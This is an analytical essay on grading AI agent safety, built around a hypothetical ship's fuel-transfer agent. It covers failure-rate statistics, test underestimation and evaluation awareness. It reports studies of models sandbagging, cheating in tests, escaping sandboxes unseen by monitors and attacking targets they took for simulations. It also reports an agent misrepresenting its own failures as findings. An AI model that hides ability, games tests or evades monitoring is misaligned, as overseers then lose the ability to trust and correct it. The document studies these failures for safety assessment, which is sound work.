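### What a usable propensity figure must state

Propensity seems stable enough to grade only under stated conditions. Without them, an assessor can't tell whether a percentage applies to the ship. The supplier should state at least five conditions, and the crew should report any change in them.

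| Condition | What the fuel agent's supplier might state | A change that would call for new trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, with its settings and standing instructions | The supplier retrains the model to write better logs |
| Affordances | It can propose commands and message engineers, but cannot reach the valve controller | A technician connects it to the maintenance console |
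| Surrounding agents | It works alone and reads no other agent's records | It starts sharing a log with the cargo agent |
| Incentives | Skipping a tank check saves ten minutes, and the supplier rewards completed transfers in training | The shipping company sets a shorter turnaround time |
| Scenario set | The situations covered, the definition of an unsafe act, the wording of the task, and whether the supplier had access to the scenarios | The supplier uses the scenarios in training |

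The supplier should also give a separate rate for each important situation, along with the number of runs behind it. An overall rate of 0.5% for skipping the tank check would hide the danger when a transfer is late. It would be more useful to report that this release, working alone and without access to the valves, skipped the check in 20% of runs when a transfer was late and in 0.1% when it was on time. The officer would then know when to read the proposals most carefully, and the ship's designers would have a reason to make the valve controller refuse any transfer without a recorded tank check.

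## How much observed behaviour does a grade need?

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose the fuel agent has proposed n commands, none of them dangerous. If each command independently has a chance p of being dangerous, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n.

An assessor who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate of bad commands, p, at which a clean record of n commands would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

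At 200 commands a day, the ship's agent issues 3,000 commands in 15 days. If all of them are clean, its rate of bad commands could still be 0.1%, or one every five days.

| Upper limit to support | Clean commands needed | Time at 200 a day | Bad commands at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days | 2 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | One every 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months | One every 50 days |
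| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years | One every 16 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 41 years | One every 14 years |

A single bad command raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate of one in a million would take 65 years instead of 41.

The same arithmetic applies to the officer, whose refusals category 3 relies on, but n is then the number of bad proposals the officer has faced. A better agent makes fewer bad proposals, so its ordinary record provides less evidence about the officer. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the officer sees 73 bad ones a year, and stopping all of them would show only that the officer misses no more than about 4%. If one in 100,000 is bad, the officer sees fewer than one a year, and the log provides almost no evidence about the officer's vigilance.

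### Testing for very low failure rates

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected wait for a single failure was 1.1 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing would still take too long if engineers repaired faults along the way. For one program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

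Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If an observer begins with no opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it will run without failure for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 15 days without failure, this observer would give the fuel agent only an even chance of another 15.

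Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The fuel agent can be tested faster than flight software or cars because it makes few decisions and a simulator can present them quickly. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. At ten seconds per simulated command, 100 copies of the fuel agent could process 3 million commands in three and a half days. Collecting the evidence from a ship's real operation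 would take the full 41 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the checks detect failures. An expert who spent one minute on each of the 3 million commands would need about 25 working years, so software would have to judge most of them.

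That software may also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) put known errors into documents for an early-stage auditing system. Their monitors could not distinguish those runs from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the effect. If the ship's checker similarly failed to detect overfilled tanks, even 3 million clean results would provide no evidence about overfilling.

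Measurement still has some use despite these limits. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is a reasonable answer to MIL-STD-882E's blanket rule against using historical failure data for software.

Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidance that assessors should never assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which leads plants to install separate protection. If the ship's pressure trip stops 999 of every 1,000 bad commands, an agent that issues one bad command in 1,000 would get a bad command past the trip about once in a million commands. Fifteen clean days could support the agent's one-in-1,000 rate.

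The multiplication is valid only if the agent's errors are independent of the trip's failures. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli described, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A mechanical trip has less in common with the agent than those programs had with each other. But if the agent's usual mistake is to overfill a tank at normal pressure, the trip will never stop it.

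### Combining tests with engineering evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. In a Bayesian analysis, they express this as starting probabilities and update them as results arrive. A full analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can give with much confidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors make only a few statements about the failure rate, then use the least favourable starting probabilities that fit them.

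Suppose the engineering evidence justifies 90% confidence that the fuel agent's bad-command rate is at most one in 100,000. The ship wants to claim that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000. The least favourable assumption places the 90% exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where a bad agent is most likely to survive testing. After n clean commands, confidence in the claim is at least:

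θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Here θ is the starting confidence of 0.9, a is one in 100,000 and b is one in 1,000. Confidence reaches 95% after about 750 clean commands, or just under four days. With a starting confidence of 50%, that takes nearly 3,000 clean commands, about the same as the simple limit.

The saving is useful but modest. An assessor who wanted to claim a rate of one in a million for the ship, and started out 90% confident in a rate of one in 100 million, would still need about 755,000 clean commands, or ten years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with a different kind of starting belief. An assessor who has tested for only 1,000 hours can't claim a median of a million hours to failure without essentially believing it before the test.

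The supplier also has to justify the 90%, perhaps by pointing to its earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has succeeded in all k earlier projects, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one a (k + 1)/(k + 2) chance of success. Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But the supplier would have to establish each success, which takes 300,000 clean commands per product for a failure rate of one in 100,000. It would also have to show that the new agent resembles the other eight, and there is no agreed measure of similarity.

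In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested using good engineering practice as evidence that software contains no faults, which would make *a* zero in the formula. That is plausible for a small valve controller, because an engineer can check every rule in it. It is hard to justify for a learned agent, because an engineer can learn little about its commands from its code.

### How older standards count experience

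Safety engineers already have rules for using a product's history. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers treat an existing component as "proven in use". The component must have a clearly limited function, and records of its use must show that dangerous design faults are unlikely. The records must cover the same version under the same or very similar conditions, and engineers must analyse any differences. Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, applicants can get credit for service history if they show that they controlled changes, that users reported problems reliably and that the earlier use resembles the planned one.

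According to both documents, experience does not easily justify the strictest claims. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its top safety level, yet recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

The requirement for unchanged software is especially hard to apply to learned agents. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, covers only components that finish learning before they enter service.

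Each version of a fuel agent that its supplier retrains every month would propose at most about 6,000 commands on one ship. Even a perfect month could support a limit of only one in 2,000. Pooling the records of 50 ships would help if they all ran the same version, but the count would still restart with each update. It would restart even when the update is a repair because, as Littlewood and Strigini explained, a repair can introduce a new fault of unknown size, and a long clean run seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't.

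### Why 3,000 commands may not be 3,000 trials

The 3/n limit assumes that each command is an independent trial. But the agent might issue its 200 daily commands as ten transfers of 20 commands each. If it misreads a tank at the start of a transfer, all 20 may be wrong.

Statisticians allow for correlated results by dividing the number of commands by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of commands in a group and r is the correlation between their results. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 commands carry about as much information as 286 separate ones. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

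Ships running the same model are also less independent than they appear. If the model misreads one type of gauge, it will do so on every ship that has one. A thousand voyages on similar ships could fail to reveal a fault that appears on the first ship with different equipment.

Conditions also change over time. If the fuel agent skips tank checks mainly when the ship is behind schedule, which happens on one day in fifty, a 15-day trial has a 74% chance of including no late day. The assessor would then have a fair estimate only of how the agent behaves when the ship is on time. A year-long log would include about seven late days, though these tend to cluster when the weather is bad or a port is congested.

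An agent can also fail at a task it has just completed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of ordinary computer tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of them but all ten times on only about 36%. When two of three runs included cosmetic changes, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three fell from 61% to 56%. A test that tries each fuel transfer once would therefore miss many that the agent gets wrong only sometimes.

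Better models have not removed this problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, running each task five times. They scored the models on consistency, on how well they coped with faults and rewording, and on how well their stated confidence matched their results. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy did, although the newest models broke safety rules much less often.

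Rabanser and colleagues kept safety violations out of their overall score, because an average can hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time. They also recommended requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but not as a replacement for that person.

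### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Several research teams have tried to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured p, the chance of a harmful output, for each test prompt. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores were. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which they extended to estimate p for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

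When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. Across all their sample sizes, the average errors for specific harmful outputs were considerable:

| What they forecast | Average error, as a factor |
|---|---|
| Risk from the single worst prompt | About 50 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | About 6 to 7 |
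| Chance of at least one harmful output | About 20, from 1,000 prompts |

The forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, which is dangerous because a low forecast makes an agent look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when conditions change. A factor of 50 is too imprecise to show that a fuel agent just meets a limit, but a supplier could still learn from the forecast that an apparently clean agent is likely to fail at least once in a year's 73,000 commands.

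Other methods need even fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper, describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful outputs more often, and then correcting for the difference. This method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas under the 3/n rule, supporting that limit would take 30,000 samples with no harmful outputs. But each estimate applies to one prompt, and an assessor needs access to the model's internal workings.

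In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models would produce extremely long answers, using only the models' answers and as few as 200 evaluations. They split a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, so that a one-in-1,000 event might become three successive one-in-ten events. They warned against treating the figures as rates in real use, because their prompts were artificial and the results varied greatly with how they generated the prompts.

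OpenAI's method is the easiest to imagine using on a ship. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

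The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attributed most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real service. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

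The fuel agent's supplier could replay a year of recorded situations through each new version before installing it. If all 73,000 proposals were sound, and the situations were independent and still typical, the upper limit on the rate of unsound proposals would be about one in 24,000. This would recover much of the evidence lost in a monthly update. However, the log contains only situations that the old version encountered, and a new version might lead the ship into different ones. Replay also cannot be relied on to reveal the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

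### A stricter grade needs less evidence

Suppose the supplier claims a bad-command rate of one in a million, and the agent proposes a dangerous transfer within its first 3,000 commands. If the claim were true, the chance of a bad command that early would be about 0.3%. That is good reason to reject the claim after 15 days, although confirming it from the ship's log would have taken 41 years.

The difference is greater still when the grade depends on a limit that should never fail. To get category 3, the project must show that independent protections cover every known route to a fire. If the agent gets even one command to a valve without the officer's approval, the project has lost one of those protections and should move to category 2 until it has closed the route. Ten years without such an event would not rule out such a route. Grading too leniently is also the worse error, because it leaves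 a potentially fatal function with too little analysis, whereas grading too strictly wastes some.

A bad command that the officer and the trip could both have stopped should, by contrast, be judged against the total number of commands. A hundred ships whose agents meet a limit of one bad command in 100,000 would produce about 73 bad commands a year. If any one of them triggered a stricter grade, every large fleet would fail, and crews would have a reason to keep poor records. The project should decide before the trial how many bad commands would change the grade.

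A bad record should still count after an update, even though a clean one does not. Even if the supplier retrains the agent and says the fault is fixed, the ship should keep the stricter grade until the new version has run long enough that the old one would almost certainly have failed again. If the old version proposed one bad command in 1,000, that would take about 3,000 clean commands in the conditions that caused the original failures.

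## How far can tests misjudge an agent?

A larger sample makes a test result more precise, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Testers may fail to draw out everything an agent can do, or may set it tasks that are easier than the real job. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Sources of the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model could do with better prompting, tools, computing power or training. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's capability test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers ask the fuel agent to plan a way around the pressure trip and it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts and tools they gave it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly criticizes academic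 papers that make claims about a model's ability without reporting how the researchers prompted and equipped it, because such claims apply only to the configuration tested.

The easiest way to raise a model's test score is to change the prompt. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used better prompts to raise one model's score on a set of computer security puzzles by 8 percentage points. That model had been trained to underperform, so the gain for an ordinary model could differ.

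Tools can matter more than wording. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, observed in 2024 that models often fail a task without tools and succeed once they have them. The fuel agent's most important tool would probably be a simulator. An agent that can try a thousand valve sequences and discard the failures needs much less skill than one that has to get the sequence right the first time.

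Models also tend to do better when they can use more computing power on each answer (inference compute). Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra capped those models' output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

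Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each task and found that repeated attempts have a similar effect. For an attack that needs to work only once, the relevant figure is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds.

Scoring choices can change a result just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to try in 64% of runs in the weakest sandbox and succeeded in 45% of the rest. If AISI had counted refusals as failures, the success rate would have been about 16%. The 45% figure is better for grading capability, since someone might find a way to stop the model refusing.

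Testers also make simple mistakes. AISI once ran a cyber test that it had accidentally made impossible for any model to solve, so a score of zero would not be evidence that a model lacked the ability being tested.

None of these figures can serve as a general allowance, because they come from different models and tasks. How hard testers should try depends on who might later get hold of the agent. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testers to match the resources of the people the developer is worried about. For the ship, that might be an intruder with a few days' access or a technician with the supplier's own tools, and the technician would justify a much more expensive test.

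### Recovering abilities that someone has hidden

Assessors can rarely measure how far a test underestimates an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's full ability. Researchers therefore build models whose full ability they know. A "password-locked" model performs below its ability unless its input contains a particular trigger, so its makers can score it with and without the trigger. By 2024, researchers were using these models to study how easily testers could recover the hidden ability. Testers could easily recover it from the early models with better prompting or further training, according to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

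Taylor and colleagues, most of whom worked at AISI, made the exercise harder by turning it into a game between two teams. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two hid part of their ability, by rule at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, and the other three were harmless. Some of the five also had odd habits meant to confuse investigators. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were hiding something, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

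In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it considered fit for deployment was underperforming on many tasks. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each.

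The methods differed a good deal in how well they worked:

| What the evaluators tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed one of the hiding models and made harmless ones look suspicious |
| Better prompts | Gained 8 points on one task, but was unreliable overall |
| Probes of the model's internal activity | Correctly indicated deception in one hiding model, but also gave false alarms |
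| Training on a correct demonstration of the test task | Restored full performance in both hiding models, and sometimes improved harmless ones |
| Training on demonstrations of other tasks | Neither removed nor detected the underperformance |
| Training the model not to refuse | Neither removed nor detected the underperformance |

A single correct demonstration was enough. The blue team missed the second hiding model partly because it had no time to train that model on the right task. Later analysis suggested that this training would have worked.

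An assessor who only needs to grade ability has an easier job than the blue team, which risked wrongly accusing a harmless model of hiding its ability when it improved after training. The assessor can use the higher score, because the fire risk is the same whether the agent had been hiding the ability or had misunderstood the format of the questions.

Taylor and colleagues warned against expecting the same success everywhere. Both hiding models came from one original model, and ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes newer test models that resist both prompting and training much better than the early ones. It therefore seems that assessors should at least try training on a demonstration,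 but a model that still scores low afterwards may have the ability anyway.

Deliberate underperformance may not be the usual reason an agent scores badly. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found models could underperform when told to, but as of its December 2025 report had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. If the fuel agent scores badly on a dangerous task, the first thing to check is probably whether it lacked a tool or had a poor prompt.

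### When an agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, threatens validity because a test of conduct is useful only if the agent behaves roughly as it would at work. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, a finding reported with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This supports Anthropic's warning that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

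The 96% does not show how much the model's conduct changed, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway. Comparing its suspicious runs with the rest would not establish how much it changed either, because the other runs are very few and may differ in some other way, such as having a more realistic scenario.

A model may react to being tested without ever mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in settings that looked like tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, one model still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller model used it 65 points more often.

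To measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its conduct, experimenters have to change the suspicion while keeping the rest of the test the same. When Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted suspicion into the written reasoning of openly available models, or removed it, the models' answers barely changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this result with two others. In one, voiced suspicion made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In the other, reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions, so a model may seem safer after training partly because it has become better at recognising tests.

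Anthropic inhibited one of a Claude model's internal representations of being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to a passage Ivanov quotes from the company's report. The model then behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did, but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the experiments reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the largest change came from adding one line to the start of the prompt. In a test environment that invited cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The researcher called the work very tentative and had picked the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. Still, the two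 successive versions reacted very differently, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a correction worked out for one version applies to the next.

Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes experiments that steered open models towards or away from test awareness. With more awareness, the model QwQ carried out harmful tasks in realistic settings 56% of the time instead of 36%, possibly because it took the tasks for an exercise. By contrast, Qwen3's rate rose from about 20% to 42% with less awareness.

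Recent results from OpenAI may help explain the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the purpose wrong most often. An agent's behavior may therefore depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it suspects a test. The fuel agent might skip a tank check because it thinks the test is about speed, or check the tank with unusual care because it thinks the test is about checks.

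Anthropic has a measure that is closer to conduct than voiced suspicion is. Its investigators examine the model's internal states for signs that recognising a test shaped a concrete choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticised Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer cannot use the 43% to adjust any other figure.

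Bad conduct in a test should still count against an agent that thought the test was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI exercise. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommended treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model believes about its surroundings. On the ship, an agent that proposes a dangerous transfer "because this is only a drill" could make the same mistake when there is no drill.

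### When a good score overstates ability

Tests can also make an agent look better than it is. Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers may train their models on similar ones. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because the tests assess single tools rather than whole projects involving several AI systems.

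Epoch AI tried to measure the difference by giving models its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its reviewers graded the output as they would an employee's, so 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Hong and colleagues considered all of those tasks failures, since a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

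The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have agents check their own proposals.

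The October leaders, by contrast, did equally well on Epoch's work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives them index scores of 166 (GPT-6 Astra) and 164 (Fable 5.1). A near tie on benchmarks therefore went with a tie at work in October and a 17-point difference the next month. Someone choosing a fuel agent by benchmark scores would have had no warning of that difference.

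Epoch's test somewhat understates how useful models are overall. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks are still hard for models. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The elicitation gap applies here too, since better instructions or tools might have raised the scores.

The direction of a test's error matters for a safety grade. If a test overstates the fuel agent's ability to plan a way around the trip, the project does some unnecessary analysis, but if it overstates how reliably the agent plans ordinary transfers, the ship may cut the time its officer spends on reviews, which could get someone killed. An average score is particularly misleading as a measure of reliability, because a plan that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95% even if the one it misses is the tank check.

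### An allowance that changes the grade

Suppose the fuel agent runs on a small model, and the buyer will count the pressure trip as an independent protection only if the agent has less than a 5% chance of planning a way around it. If the trip does not count, the agent moves from category 3 to category 2, and the supplier has to provide the code analysis.

Testers can't try the real task, but experts estimate that it would take a person 40 hours. On shorter tasks of the same kind, the agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour. METR's formula for the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b), where t is the task length, h is the horizon and b is the steepness. With t = 40 hours, h = 1 hour and b = 1, the chance is 1/41, or about 2.4%, so the agent passes.

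If better tools and more computing power tripled the horizon, the chance would become 1 / (1 + 40/3), or about 7%, and the agent would fail. A smaller increase would also change the grade, because the chance reaches 5% when (40 / h)^b = 19, which for b = 1 means a horizon of 2.1 hours.

The result depends heavily on b:

| Steepness (b) | Chance as measured | Chance if the horizon is three times longer | Increase in horizon that would change the grade |
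|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 9.2 times |

The last column is the most useful, because an assessor can work it out without knowing the size of the gap and then judge whether a gap that large is plausible. METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol grew more than sixfold when METR excluded the attempts in which the model cheated instead of counting them as failures. A change that size would overturn the result in the first row but not the second. So if b is 1, the supplier should not get category 3 on this evidence. If b is 2, the claim is reasonable, provided the testers have measured b well and the curve still holds for tasks much longer than the ones they used.

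A similar calculation applies to conduct. If the fuel agent skipped a tank check in 1% of test runs but reacted to tests as strongly as Fable 5.2 reacted to that one line, it could skip nearly 5% of checks in real use. At 200 proposals a day, that is nearly ten skipped checks instead of two. The true rate could also be below 1%, because some agents behave worse when they recognize a test, but a cautious buyer would not assume this.

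### Making the error smaller

A fixed safety margin is simple, but somebody has to choose its size. Developers' alert levels are margins of this kind, and Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer because it could not justify a precise figure. For the ship, it would be better to test the agent with increasing effort and record how the score changes. If doubling the testers' time and computing power still raises the score noticeably, the margin needs to be wide. If the score has levelled off, more time and computing power would probably add little, though a different kind of training might still reveal more ability.

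Fine-tuning by the evaluators has the best experimental support. The evaluators need a copy of the model they can train, which an outside assessor often won't have, and a correct demonstration of the task. Demonstrations of other tasks did not help in AISI's game, so a ship's assessor would need an engineer to use a simulator to find at least one way around the trip. That takes some effort, but the project team would want to know about it anyway.

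Outside testers have less reason than the supplier to stop looking early, but their access depends on the developer. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI got a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later in the year. A navy could avoid this problem by writing access to the model into the purchase contract. It would also have to pay for enough hours of testing, because even AISI's blue team ran out of time with only five models to examine.

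An agent is less likely to recognise a test that is more realistic. AISI built a tool that imitates an AI company's internal coding work. Models tested with it considered whether they were being tested substantially less often than they did in the standard version of the software it was based on. The fuel agent's testers could go further by replaying recorded voyages, as Williams and colleagues did with conversations.

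Records of real use largely avoid the problem, because the agent is at work rather than being tested. OpenAI acknowledged that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence from AI companies, since users' conversations are private, but a ship's owner already has the fuel log. The log is most useful for checking how often the agent skips steps or ignores restrictions. It is poor evidence about dangerous abilities, because nobody on board asks the agent to do something harmful, such as planning a fire. The assessor still needs elicitation tests to find out what the agent could do if someone misused it.

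### Decisions that survive a large gap

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research priorities, judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. That would be fatal to a grading scheme that depended on ruling things out, but some decisions don't:

| Decision about the fuel agent | Does it survive a large gap? | Reason |
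|---|---|---|
| Give a stricter grade because it found a way around the trip in a test | Yes | Better testing could only reveal more ability |
| Give a stricter grade because it ignored a restriction in a test | Mostly | It might behave better at work, but the safer assumption is that it won't |
| Keep it physically disconnected from the valve controller | Yes | The reason for the limit does not depend on a score |
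| Credit the trip because the agent failed to get around it | Only if the score is far below the line | A plausible gap may be enough to cross the line |
| Prefer one agent to another because it scored two points higher | No | Different prompts could reverse the order |
| Rely on it to stop and ask, because it did so in tests | No | It may have recognised the test or guessed its purpose |
| Shorten the officer's reviews because of a high benchmark score | No | The benchmark may be easier than the job |

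The supplier can make the fourth decision less fragile by changing the ship instead of the test. If the trip is purely mechanical and a second trip detects overfilled tanks, the agent has fewer ways to start a fire, and the rest should take longer to plan. If the task in the worked example took a person 400 hours instead of 40, the measured chance with b = 1 would fall to about 0.25%, and the horizon would have to be 21 times longer before the grade changed.

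## How can an agent's influence over a hazardous outcome be measured?

Even a test that measured the fuel agent's ability perfectly would not show how much difference the agent makes to the chance of a fire. That also depends on the officer, the pressure trip and what the ship would do without the agent. Counterfactual influence takes all of these into account. It is the amount by which the chance of a hazardous outcome changes when something else replaces the agent's output:

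influence = chance of the hazard with the agent's output − chance of the hazard with a stated replacement

A positive result means the agent makes the hazard more likely than the replacement would, and a negative result means it makes the hazard less likely.

### From a bad proposal to an open valve

Suppose one in 500 of the agent's proposals is hazardous. At 200 proposals a day, that is 0.4 hazardous proposals a day. If the officer stops 95% of them, 0.02 a day reach the trip. Because the trip reacts only to excess pressure, it stops only half of those, and 0.01 a day take effect.

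Now suppose the officer stops only 45%, a figure the ship could find by planting known bad proposals among the real ones.

| | Officer stops 95% | Officer stops 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous proposals a day | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hazardous commands that get past the officer | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Hazardous commands that also get past the trip | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Share of hazardous proposals that take effect | 2.5% | 27.5% |

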